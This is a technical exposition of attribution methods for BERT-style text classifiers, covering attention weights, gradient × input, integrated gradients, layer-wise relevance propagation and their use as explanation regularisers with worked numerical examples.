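# Layer-wise and input-level attribution in transformers, and their use as training regularisers

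## Text classifiers, token attributions and human rationales

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as film reviews into positive and negative ones. Many classifiers are neural networks with a hundred million or more adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers why the network put a particular review in the positive class. An attribution partly explains the decision by giving each word or word fragment in the text a score for how much it contributed to the network's output. Researchers mostly use attributions to inspect a classifier after training, but some also use them during training. These researchers collect texts in which people have marked the words that justify the label, and add a training penalty that grows when the attribution favours other words.

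Most readers would call the review "a truly wonderful film" positive and would point to "truly wonderful" as the reason. A classifier may also label it positive for a different reason, and it is surprisingly hard to determine whether it relied on those two words.

### Inside a BERT-style classifier

The text classifiers discussed here follow the design introduced in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The design is old for the field, but people still use it where decisions have to be quick and cheap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists such classifiers first among five families of fast decision models. Roitman estimates that specialised models can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a large language model that writes out its answer typically needs between half a second and five seconds.

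Text enters BERT as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. The software puts a special classification token (CLS) before the text and a separator token after it, so the four-word review takes up six positions. Each position starts as a vector called its embedding, which is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token, one for its place in the sequence and one for the sentence it belongs to, since BERT can take sentences in pairs. In the smaller of the two original versions, each vector has 768 numbers.

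These vectors then pass through a stack of 12 layers, each of which updates them. The vector at one position after a given layer is that position's hidden state. All the layers share a structure that comes from the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), and each has two main parts.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. The layer multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the CLS position, it takes the dot product of the CLS query with the key at every position, divides by the square root of the key's length d_k, and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the value vectors under those weights. For all positions at once:

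Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

If the CLS position puts a weight of 0.5 on "wonderful" and 0.2 on "truly", with 0.3 spread over the rest, the value vector of "wonderful" makes up half of the weighted average. Each layer runs twelve of these computations, called heads, in parallel with separate matrices, and another matrix combines their outputs.

The other part, the feed-forward network, consists of two linear maps with a simple nonlinear function between them. It processes each position separately, so it passes no information between words.

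A residual connection around each of the two parts adds the part's input back to its output. LayerNorm then rescales the sum by subtracting the mean of the vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation and applying a learned scale and shift. Vaswani and colleagues write this step as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)). Because of the residual connection, the hidden state at "film" keeps some of its earlier content from layer to layer, while attention adds content from the other words. After several layers, the vector at "film" may hold much information about "wonderful". This mixing causes most of the difficulty in reading attributions off a single layer.

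A small classification head uses only the CLS vector from the last layer. It multiplies this vector by one learned row of weights per class to give each class a score, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The word "wonderful" can therefore affect the prediction only through information that attention has carried to the CLS position, either directly or through other positions. Devlin and colleagues first trained the network to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. They then fine-tuned it, adjusting all of its parameters on labelled examples of each task. The 12-layer version reached 93.5% accuracy on film-review snippets from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST).

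### Attributions and human rationales

An attribution for "a truly wonderful film" is a list of four numbers, ignoring special tokens. Their meaning depends on how one defines a contribution, and there is more than one reasonable definition. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Suppose the inputs record whether "truly" and "wonderful" are present. Integrated gradients, a common method, adds up the model's rate of change along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. If both words are missing from the reference, each gets a score of ½. If the reference already contains "truly", then "truly" gets 0 and "wonderful" gets 1. Both answers are correct for the comparison they make, so two methods can disagree about a prediction without either being mistaken. Such disagreement is common.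 Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

A human rationale is the set of words in a text that a person marked as the reason for its label. Researchers store it as a row of ones and zeros, such as 0, 1, 1, 0. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets with such annotations, including one of 2,000 full-length film reviews. Annotators agree well but do not mark exactly the same words. On a sample of 96 film reviews, agreement between individual annotators and the majority was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

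SST, which later experiments use heavily, is slightly unusual because its annotators did not highlight reasons. They rated the sentiment of every phrase in each sentence's syntax tree, and Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, converted the ratings into rationales with a heuristic that selects the strongly rated phrases. On average, these rationales cover 6.5 of 19.3 words, or about a third. They are a fair substitute for what a person would mark in a short review, though they are closer to a list of emotive phrases than to anyone's stated reasons.

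A human rationale may also lack information that a model needs. When Carton and colleagues deleted everything except the rationale, RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, preserved its original predictions less well than logistic regression or random forests did on five of six datasets, even though it was the most accurate model. Conversely, a rationale alone can make a model more confident than the full text does. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), a model assigned a higher probability of positive sentiment to an SST review's rationale, "the greatest family-oriented", than to the whole review, so the unmarked words lowered that probability.

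### Plausible and faithful

An attribution is plausible if it agrees with the human rationale, and faithful if it reflects what the model used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility more broadly, as how convincing an explanation is to people. Unlike this broader notion, agreement with marked words can be computed.

An attribution can have either property without the other. Suppose the positive reviews in a training set tend to contain "film" and the negative ones "movie". A classifier could learn this pattern and label our review positive because of its last word, "film". An attribution with high scores on "truly wonderful" would then look right to readers but be wrong about the classifier. A faithful attribution would single out "film". Although that looks silly, it is far more useful because it exposes the shortcut.

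Jacovi and Goldberg describe a purer case of plausibility without faithfulness, in which a separate text generator learns from human-written explanations and supplies one for each decision. Its explanations resemble those people write, but nothing ties them to how the classifier reached its decision. They worry that a judge shown a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive explanation will take the explanation for the model's reasoning. They also argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because anyone able to tell whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they go further and call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

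Tests of faithfulness therefore work on the model itself, usually by deleting words. Write m(x) for the probability the model gives to its predicted class on text x, and r for the words with the highest attribution scores. DeYoung and colleagues use two measures:

- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r), which should be large if the model needed those words;
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone), which should be near zero if those words were enough.

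Both measures have a known weakness. Deleting words leaves fragments such as "a film", which are unlike most of the model's training text, so some of the change in probability may come from the unusual input rather than from losing the deleted words.

Still, the measures capture something that agreement with human annotators does not. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains a classifier so that its attention matches the words annotators marked. Giving this match more weight in training improved agreement with the annotators and left accuracy stable. The classifier scored 0.417 on comprehensiveness, but a BERT baseline did better when explained with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the text.

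### Rationale AUC

The usual measure of an attribution's plausibility is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Rationale AUC is the chance, in percent, that the attribution gives a random word from the rationale a higher score than a random word from outside it, with ties counting half.

Suppose an attribution method produces these scores for the review:

| Token | Score | In the rationale? |
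|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | no |
| truly | 0.20 | yes |
| wonderful | 0.45 | yes |
| film | 0.30 | no |

"Wonderful" scores higher than both "a" and "film", while "truly" scores higher than "a" but lower than "film". Three of the four pairs are ordered correctly, so the AUC is 75. Random scores would give 50 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it.

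The AUC can fall below 50. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) applied six attribution methods to ordinary SST classifiers trained without rationales. The average AUC ranged from 27.9 to 59.0 depending on the method, and the top layer's attention weights scored 35.6. Since the AUC depends on the attribution method as well as the classifier, it makes little sense to quote one for a classifier alone. It can also be misleadingly high when the rationale is a small part of a long text, which is why the paper also reports average precision. The AUC measures only plausibility, so an attribution for the classifier that relies on the word "film" could score 100 and be entirely unfaithful.

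### Local and global methods

Attribution methods differ in how much of the network they take into account. Ferreira and colleagues call a method local if it uses the workings of a single layer. Their example is top-layer attention, which takes the last layer's attention weights from the CLS position to each position, averages them over the heads, and uses the results as scores. This takes little extra computation, since the network already computes the weights. But the inputs to the last layer are hidden states that eleven earlier layers have already mixed. A weight of 0.4 on the position of "film" therefore applies to a vector that may by then carry mostly "wonderful". The weight describes the top layer correctly but is misleading when read as a score for the word. DeYoung and colleagues suspect that this mixing of inputs is why attention weights so often fail as faithful explanations.

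A global method traces the output back through all the layers to the input tokens. Attention rollout does this by multiplying the attention matrices of all layers, and gradient × input does it by multiplying each token's embedding by the derivative of the class score with respect to that embedding. Global methods can still leave out parts of the computation, but their scores are intended to describe the input words themselves.

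In the wider literature on explainable AI, a "local" explanation concerns one prediction, while a "global" explanation describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Sarpong and Commey use "local" that way in their title, and by that usage every attribution discussed so far is local, including attention rollout. The distinction that Ferreira and colleagues draw concerns the depth of the network, not the number of examples.

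The other confusion comes from the name of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP is a global method, although its name suggests one for single layers. "Layer-wise" refers to how it passes a score back through the network, one layer at a time, to the input. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to explain image classifiers, and *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) brought it to text with a small convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. LRP starts from the score of one class. Each unit passes its share of that score to the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to how much each contributed, until the score reaches the word vectors. Adding up the shares within each word's vector gives one number per word. The rules aim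 to keep the total the same at every layer, which is called conservation. If the positive class had a score of 2.0, for example, the words might receive 0.1, 0.5, 1.2 and 0.2, which add up to 2.0.

### The explanation penalty

Explanation regularisation trains a network to reduce the difference between its attributions and human rationales. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) writes the objective as task loss + λ × explanation loss. The task loss penalises wrong labels, the explanation loss grows as the attribution departs from the rationale, and λ sets the weight of the explanation loss relative to the task loss. Joshi and colleagues hope that this will lead the model to solve the task in a way that follows human reasoning, and so to cope better with texts from new sources. But the penalty acts on the attribution, which is only a measurement of the model. For the earlier classifier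 that relies on the word "film", training could lower the explanation loss by making the classifier depend on "truly wonderful" instead. It could also keep the dependence on "film" but shift it to a part of the network that the attribution method does not cover. The explanation loss could fall just as far either way, so a low value does not show whether the model has stopped relying on "film".

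## How the gradient of a class score reaches the input tokens

Many global methods start from the gradient of the class score. For each token, the gradient is a vector of 768 numbers, one for each entry of the token's embedding. Each number is the rate at which the score changes when that entry changes slightly and the rest of the input stays the same. If the rate for one entry of "wonderful" is 0.3, raising that entry by 0.01 raises the positive score by about 0.003. The gradient depends on every layer, so it avoids the main weakness of top-layer attention. Turning it into one score per token causes other problems, mostly from attention and LayerNorm.

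### From the classification head to the embeddings

Backpropagation computes the gradient from the output downwards. The positive score s is the dot product of the CLS vector after layer 12 and w, the classification head's row of weights for the positive class, so the gradient of s with respect to that vector is w. The gradient starts at zero at the other five positions of "a truly wonderful film", because the head does not use their vectors.

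To go further down, backpropagation needs the Jacobian of each layer, which is the table of rates of change of all the layer's output numbers with respect to all its input numbers. Six positions with 768 numbers each make 4,608 inputs and as many outputs, so the table has about 21 million entries. The chain rule multiplies the Jacobians together:

∂s/∂X = w* J₁₂ J₁₁ ⋯ J₁

Here X contains the six input embeddings, J₁₂ is the Jacobian of layer 12, and w* is w with zeros added for the five other positions. In practice, software computes the product of w* and J₁₂, then the product of that result and J₁₁, and so on. It carries only one row of 4,608 numbers from layer to layer and never builds the Jacobians themselves.

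### Paths through the residual connections

A residual connection changes the Jacobian of the part it surrounds from F to I + F, where the identity matrix I stands for the connection. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, write the whole gradient as a product of such factors and note that the identity keeps it from vanishing even where F is small. Their analysis covers newer designs, which apply LayerNorm to the input of each part, whereas BERT applies it after each addition. If A and F are the Jacobians of attention and the feed-forward network, and N₁ and N₂ those of the two LayerNorms, one BERT layer has the Jacobian

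J = N₂(I + F)N₁(I + A) = N₂N₁ + N₂FN₁ + N₂N₁A + N₂FN₁A

The four terms correspond to four routes the gradient can take back through the layer. It can bypass both parts, or pass through the feed-forward network only, attention only, or both. Twelve layers give 4¹², or about 16.8 million, paths from the score to the embeddings, and the full gradient is the sum over all of them.

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) introduced this view for image networks. Path lengths follow a binomial distribution (*Multi-Residual Networks*, 2016), so most paths through BERT's 24 parts include about 12 of them. The count alone doesn't show where the gradient comes from, because every part on a path also rescales the gradient. In a 110-layer image network, Veit and colleagues found that most of the gradient came from paths only 10 to 34 layers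 deep. BERT may well differ, since each of its paths also goes through all 24 LayerNorms.

Only attention moves information between positions, so the 4,096 paths that avoid it in every layer start and end at the CLS position. Every path from the score to "wonderful" goes through attention at least once.

### Value path and weight path

For one attention head, the output at position i is the weighted average yᵢ = Σₘ aᵢₘvₘ, where aᵢₘ is the weight that position i puts on position m, and vₘ is the value vector there. The hidden state xⱼ can change this average through the content that goes into it or through the weights. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) calls these routes the value path and the weight path, and writes the Jacobian as their sum:

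∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = aᵢⱼW_V + Σₘ vₘ ∂aᵢₘ/∂xⱼ

The value path, aᵢⱼW_V, is the attention weight times the learned matrix that produces the values. It describes how the output at position i changes when the content at position j changes and the attention weights stay fixed. The rest of the gradient is the weight path, which describes the effect of changes in the attention weights with the content held fixed. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the same split under the names "value pathway" and "score pathway", with an identity matrix added for the residual connection.

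In the backward pass, the value path distributes the gradient over the tokens in proportion to attention. If gᵢ is the gradient at output yᵢ, the value vector at position j receives Σᵢ aᵢⱼgᵢ. In BERT's top layer, only the CLS position has a gradient to pass back. With the attention weights from the earlier example, the value vector of "wonderful" receives half of that gradient and the value vector of "truly" receives a fifth. One layer down, all six positions have a gradient, and each distributes its gradient over all six.

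The weight path depends on how the output reacts to the attention logits, which are the scaled dot products of queries and keys before the softmax. If zᵢⱼ is the logit for position j, then

∂yᵢ/∂zᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ(vⱼ − yᵢ)

Raising the logit of "wonderful" moves the average towards the value vector of "wonderful". The move is large if the word already has a fair amount of weight and its value vector is far from the current average. A hidden state affects logits as a key, when other positions attend to it, and as a query, when its own position attends to others. A change in the query shifts all the logits for that position. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) shows that the query's term contains a covariance, which measures how much the hidden states vary around their average under the attention weights.

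The weight path vanishes when all the value vectors in the average are identical, because reweighting identical vectors doesn't change their average. Lu (2026) proves in *Mean Mode Screaming* that the gradient with respect to the logits is then exactly zero. In a 400-layer image generator whose training failed, the hidden states at different positions became nearly the same, and the gradients of the query and key matrices fell by a factor of roughly 10,000. A working classifier has to keep the hidden states at different positions distinct, so its weight path probably shrinks much less.

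The gradient through the weight path also shrinks when attention is very concentrated. If a head puts 0.999 of its weight on "wonderful", small changes in the logits hardly change the weights, and *Echo* (2026) shows that the gradient with respect to the query shrinks accordingly. The head's concentration on "wonderful" may decide the prediction, but a gradient-based attribution can understate its importance because no small change would undo it.

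### Gradient sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a disproportionate share of attention from many positions, often without carrying much information. In language models, the sink is usually the first token. The formula for the value path implies that a token with large attention weights from many positions also receives gradients from all of them.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, measured this in language models with 100 million to 9 billion parameters, some of which they trained themselves. At the point where the hidden states enter attention, they compared the size of the gradient at the first token with the average over the next 31 tokens. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100. The excess came through the keys and especially the values, while the gradients of the queries stayed fairly flat. When Chen and colleagues trained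 a 300-million-parameter model with a component that weakens the value path of tokens with small value vectors, the ratio fell from about 40 to 5.6 although the attention sink remained, which suggests that most of the concentration comes through the value path.

These figures do not transfer directly to a BERT classifier. In the study's models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the first token is visible to all. The study also measures gradients of the training loss, summed over a batch of texts. Most of the excess does not reach far down the network, because the first token's hidden state is unusually large in these models and backpropagation through the normalisation step divides by that size. In most layers, the size of the gradient that reaches the layer below therefore changes only mildly.

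But the formula for the value path holds in BERT too, so gradient will collect at the separator token if many positions attend to it. A large gradient at a sink is also poor evidence of a large contribution, because sink tokens tend to have small value vectors and so add little to the average despite their high weight in it.

### Gradient × input on two tokens

Gradient × input scores a token by multiplying each of its 768 rates of change by the matching entry of the embedding and adding up the products. In a linear model, each product is a coefficient times a value, and the scores add up to the output apart from any constant term. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove that the scores also add up to the output in classical image networks built from linear maps and piecewise linear functions, if the contributions of the constants, or biases, are included. They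 think this explains why gradient-based attributions worked well on those networks. Transformers contain other operations that break this equality.

The two-word text "wonderful film" shows how attention breaks it. Suppose each word's hidden state is a single number, 2 for "wonderful" and −1 for "film", and the query is fixed so that each word's value and attention logit both equal that number. The softmax then gives "wonderful" a weight of e²/(e² + e⁻¹) = 0.953 and "film" a weight of 0.047. The output is 0.953 × 2 − 0.047 × 1 = 1.858.

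If a word has number x and attention weight a, and the output is y, the derivative of y with respect to x is a + a(x − y). The first term comes from the value path and the second from the weight path. The derivative is 1.088 for "wonderful" and −0.088 for "film". Multiplying each derivative by its input gives the scores in the top row of the table. The bottom row shows the scores with the attention weights held constant, which leaves only the value path.

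| | "wonderful" (2) | "film" (−1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.176 | 0.088 | 2.264 |
| Attention weights held constant | 1.905 | −0.047 | 1.858 |

If we hold the attention weights constant, the scores add up exactly to the output. With the full gradient, the gradient × input scores add up to 0.407 more than the output. This excess is the variance of the two words' numbers under the attention weights, since Σ ax(x − y) is the weighted average of x² minus the square of the weighted average of x. If both words had the number 2, the excess would be zero, as in the earlier case of identical value vectors.

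The score for "film" also changes sign. Its small negative number lowers the average by 0.047. But that low number also keeps its logit low, which leaves more weight for "wonderful", and gradient × input counts this as a contribution of 0.136 from "film". A different comparison supports each sign. Deleting "film" raises the output to 2, so by this comparison the word was lowering it. Setting its number to 0 instead makes "film" take more weight from "wonderful" and reduces the output to 1.762, so by this comparison the word was raising it. An explanation penalty could still push the model in different directions depending on which of the two attributions it uses.

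Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive the general form of the excess. They treat gradient × input as a kind of relevance propagation, in which the relevance of any hidden state is its dot product with the gradient at that point, and they compare the total relevance above and below each part of the network. For an attention head whose inputs are xᵢ on the key and value side and x′ⱼ on the query side, with R for relevance, their Proposition 3.1 states

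Σᵢ R(xᵢ) + Σⱼ R(x′ⱼ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x)ᵀ ∂s/∂yⱼ

Covⱼ(q, x) is the covariance between the attention logits and the tokens, computed with the attention weights of position j. In the example the logits equal the tokens, so the covariance is their variance. The covariance appears twice in the equation because keys and queries both contribute. The example kept the query fixed, but if we treat it as an input with the value 1, and each logit as the query times the word's number, the query also gets a score of 0.407. The scores then add up to 2.671, while the output is 1.858.

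The proposition assumes that the logits and the tokens have a weighted average of zero, which Ali and colleagues say they need only to simplify the equation. The two extra terms in their general equation are covariances even without this assumption, so the factor of 2 does not depend on it. The equation leaves out the constants that BERT adds to its queries and keys. Tokens with high logits usually differ systematically from tokens with low ones, so the covariance is rarely zero in a trained model.

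### Why LayerNorm nearly cancels the total

Attention increases or decreases the total relevance, but LayerNorm reduces it to nearly zero. The sum of gradient × input over a vector's entries is the rate at which the score changes as all the entries grow in proportion, so a sum of 2 means that making every entry 1% larger raises the score by about 0.02. When every entry of LayerNorm's input grows by 1%, so does the standard deviation it divides by. The output and the score therefore stay almost the same, and the sum is nearly zero.

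The vector (3, 1, −1, −3) has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.236. If the score is the first entry after normalisation, 1.342, gradient × input assigns the four entries 0.402, −0.179, 0.045 and −0.268. The positive and negative values cancel, so the total is zero even though the score is 1.342.

Real LayerNorm adds a small constant ε to the variance so that it never divides by zero, which makes the cancellation slightly incomplete. Proposition 3.2 of Ali and colleagues gives the exact factor:

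Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = ε/(ε + Var[x]) · Σᵢ R(yᵢ)

With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance gets through. The proposition covers subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean conserves the total relevance, so the whole loss comes from the division. The proposition leaves out the learned scale and shift that follow. The scale would not change the total, but the shift absorbs some of the relevance, as any constant does.

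The Jacobian shows the same thing. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the Jacobian for RMSNorm, a simpler version of LayerNorm that does not subtract the mean. It scales the gradient inversely with the size of the input vector and removes the gradient's component along that vector. Gradient × input is the dot product of the gradient with the input vector, so it depends only on the removed component and is therefore zero.

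The effect is especially strong in BERT because LayerNorm comes after each residual addition, so every path passes through it. At the lowest LayerNorm inside the stack, just above the attention sublayer of layer 1, the relevance at each position sums to almost zero. Any total at the vectors entering layer 1 must therefore come from that attention sublayer, through its weight path and its constants. As a result, the total of gradient × input in BERT is largely unrelated to the class score. In designs that normalise only the input of each sublayer, some relevance can bypass the LayerNorms through the residual connections.

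Mehri and colleagues trace these failures to multiplication and division. If two functions each conserve relevance, gradient × input gives their product twice the right total and their quotient a total of zero. For example, x² at x = 3 is 9, but gradient × input gives 6 × 3 = 18. Attention multiplies values by weights that depend on the same tokens, and LayerNorm divides by a number that depends on its own input, though neither fits the simple rule exactly. BERT's feed-forward network has a milder version of the problem because its nonlinear function, GELU, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = 1, GELU returns 0.841, but gradient × input gives 1.083.

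### Conservation in trained classifiers

Ali and colleagues measured the practical effect on two transformers, one trained on SST film reviews and the other on handwritten digits converted into graphs of image patches. For each example, they compared the output score with the sum of the attributions over the input. With gradient × input, the sums were far from the output scores on both datasets, and on the digits the two were almost anticorrelated. A version with repaired rules for attention and LayerNorm came much closer, and the researchers put its small remaining errors down to biases.

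Attributions that sum to the wrong total can still rank the tokens correctly. In another test, Ali and colleagues started from a text made up entirely of "unknown" tokens, put the original words back in order of attribution, highest first, and tracked the probability of the correct class. A high average probability means that the top-ranked words were enough to restore the prediction. On SST, gradient × input scored 0.847, against 0.713 for attention rollout, 0.712 for top-layer attention and 0.664 for a random order. On longer film reviews from IMDb, it scored 0.920 and rollout 0.738. On a dataset of molecules, it scored 0.646, slightly below rollout's 0.653.

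The film-review results suggest that gradient × input can help find the most important words in a review even when its values cannot be read as shares of the score. However, the SST classifier was rather weak, with an accuracy of 81.3%, and texts full of unknown tokens are as unnatural as texts with words deleted. A wrong total does not by itself affect rationale AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The sign change of "film" in the two-word example is a more serious problem because it can change that order.

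### Integrated gradients

Gradient × input measures only the effect of small changes around the actual text. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how this can fail, using a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, so gradient × input gives x a score of 0, although x is the only reason the output isn't 0. Classifiers also have flat regions. With two classes, the probability p of the predicted class changes at a rate of p(1 − p) with respect to the difference between the class scores, which is only about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Using the class score instead of the probability avoids this plateau, but not flat regions inside the network, such as those where attention is very concentrated.

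Integrated gradients avoids the problem because it covers the whole straight path from the reference input, or baseline, to the actual text. For an input x, a baseline x′ and an output F, the score of entry i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The integral averages the gradient along this line, as t goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. For the function with the plateau and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole output. For a text classifier, adding up the scores for the entries of each embedding again gives one score per token.

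The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output for the text minus the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so it also holds for networks with attention and LayerNorm. If the output for the baseline is near zero, the scores add up to approximately F(x), as conservation requires.

In the two-word example with a baseline of 0 for both words, integrated gradients gives 1.905 to "wonderful" and −0.047 to "film", the same scores as with the attention weights held constant. The scores match because the logits equal the tokens in this example, and they would not match for attention in general. Still, the example shows that averaging gradients along a path can remove the excess without changing the backward pass.

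Because integrated gradients uses only true gradients, two networks that compute the same function always get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues show that relevance propagation lacks this property, since its scores can depend on how a network arranges its computation. They also prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only integrated gradients always gives equal scores to inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. This result is limited because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, proofs of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Averaging over many paths can satisfy the same conditions and give different scores. For example, if a function returns the smaller of its two inputs and those inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives all the credit to the 1. Averaging over the two orders in which the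 inputs could be introduced gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

They also applied the method to a text classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The method mostly highlighted sensible phrases, such as "how many" for a number. In one question about two basketball players, it also highlighted the name "charles" as a reason to expect a yes-or-no answer, which is the same kind of shortcut as the one based on "film".

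The main drawback is computing time. Software approximates the integral by averaging gradients computed at a number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. With a single point and a zero baseline, the formula reduces to gradient × input, as *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) notes. In the two-word example, 20 points give 1.934 and −0.033, a total about 2% too high. Ali and colleagues measured 0.017 seconds for gradient × input on an SST review. At that speed, computing 20 to 300 gradients one after another would take between a third of a second and five seconds, which is slow for a classifier that people chose for its speed.

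Choosing the baseline is a harder problem. The choice affects the scores here, as it did in the earlier model that multiplies two inputs. With a baseline of −1 for both words instead of 0, "film" gets a score of 0 and "wonderful" gets 2.858. With a baseline of 2, "wonderful" gets 0 and "film" gets −0.142. Each pair of scores satisfies completeness.

An all-black picture is a fairly natural baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings filled with zeros. They admit that these match no real word, but justify the choice by noting that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four options for RoBERTa: zeros, the mask token's embedding, the padding token's embedding and the mean of all embeddings. It leaves the special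 tokens unchanged in the baseline, so their scores are zero and the words' scores add up to the whole difference in output between the input and the baseline.

The mask token is a good candidate for representing missing input in models that learned to fill in hidden words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for a model that saw masked tokens throughout training, and argues that models which generate text one token at a time have no equivalent, because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. BERT was trained on masked text, but with only about 15% of the tokens hidden at once, so a review with every word masked is still an unusual input.

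An all-zero baseline has a further disadvantage in BERT, which applies a LayerNorm to the summed embeddings before layer 1. If the path scales these sums up from zero, LayerNorm returns almost the same vectors everywhere except very close to the start. Nearly all of the change in the score then happens near the baseline, where evenly spaced points can miss it. Keeping the position vectors in the baseline makes this problem less severe. *Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a transformer for microbiome data. In preliminary runs with the same integration settings, an all-zero baseline left a substantially larger gap between the attributions and the change in output than a baseline that kept the vector identifying each species.

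Completeness also does not guarantee a better ranking of the inputs. Mehri and colleagues compared attribution methods on a vision transformer by hiding the most important parts of each image first and tracking how quickly the predictions changed. Averaged over four datasets, integrated gradients scored 36.6, no better than gradient × input at 37.0, while a random order scored 26.9. The many extra gradients corrected the total but did not improve the ranking here. The test used only images and one type of model, so text classifiers may behave differently.

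## What each method leaves out inside one layer

Gradient × input and integrated gradients treat the whole network as one function from the embeddings to the class score. Other methods split a single layer's output at each position into contributions, one from each input position. This makes it easy to see which steps of the layer a method covers, and researchers can add the missing steps one at a time to measure how much each matters.

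Attribution from raw attention weights leaves out the most. It omits the value vectors, the output projection (the matrix that combines the heads), the residual connection, LayerNorm and the feed-forward network.

### Value vectors and the output projection

An attention weight gives a vector's share in the average but not the vector's size. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, add the size by writing the output of one head at position i as

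yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here W_V and b_V turn a hidden state into a value vector, and W_O is the head's part of the output projection. The contribution of position j is the length of the vector aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ). Suppose the separator token has an attention weight of 0.6 and its f(xⱼ) has length 0.5, while "wonderful" has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 4. The separator's weight is three times as large, but its contribution is 0.3, compared with 0.8 for "wonderful".

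Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages to see how often this matters. In an average head, the standard deviation of the length of f(x) was 22% of its mean, so for most words the weight is a fair guide to the contribution. The main exception is the separator, whose weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. When a head puts a lot of weight on the separator, the separator therefore tends to contribute very little, which supports the view that heads attend to it when they have nothing to add.

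Common words showed a similar pattern. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but a word's frequency was almost unrelated to its attention weight (0.06). BERT thus seems to play down words like "a" through their value vectors, and raw attention weights don't show this.

Measuring a position's contribution by the length of its vector ignores the vector's direction. If two positions contribute vectors of equal length in opposite directions, the vectors cancel out and add nothing to the head's output, yet both positions get the same positive contribution. A long vector also counts as a large contribution even when its direction has no effect on the class score.

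### The residual connection and LayerNorm

The next two steps are in Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. Write cᵢⱼ for the vector that attention carries from position j to position i, added up over the twelve heads. The residual connection adds the old hidden state xᵢ, so LayerNorm receives uᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼ. Its output is

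LayerNorm(uᵢ) = g(xᵢ) + Σⱼ g(cᵢⱼ) + β, with g(v) = γ ⊙ (v − mean(v)) / s(uᵢ)

where γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The split works because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The standard deviation s(uᵢ) has no such property, so every piece uses the standard deviation of the full sum.

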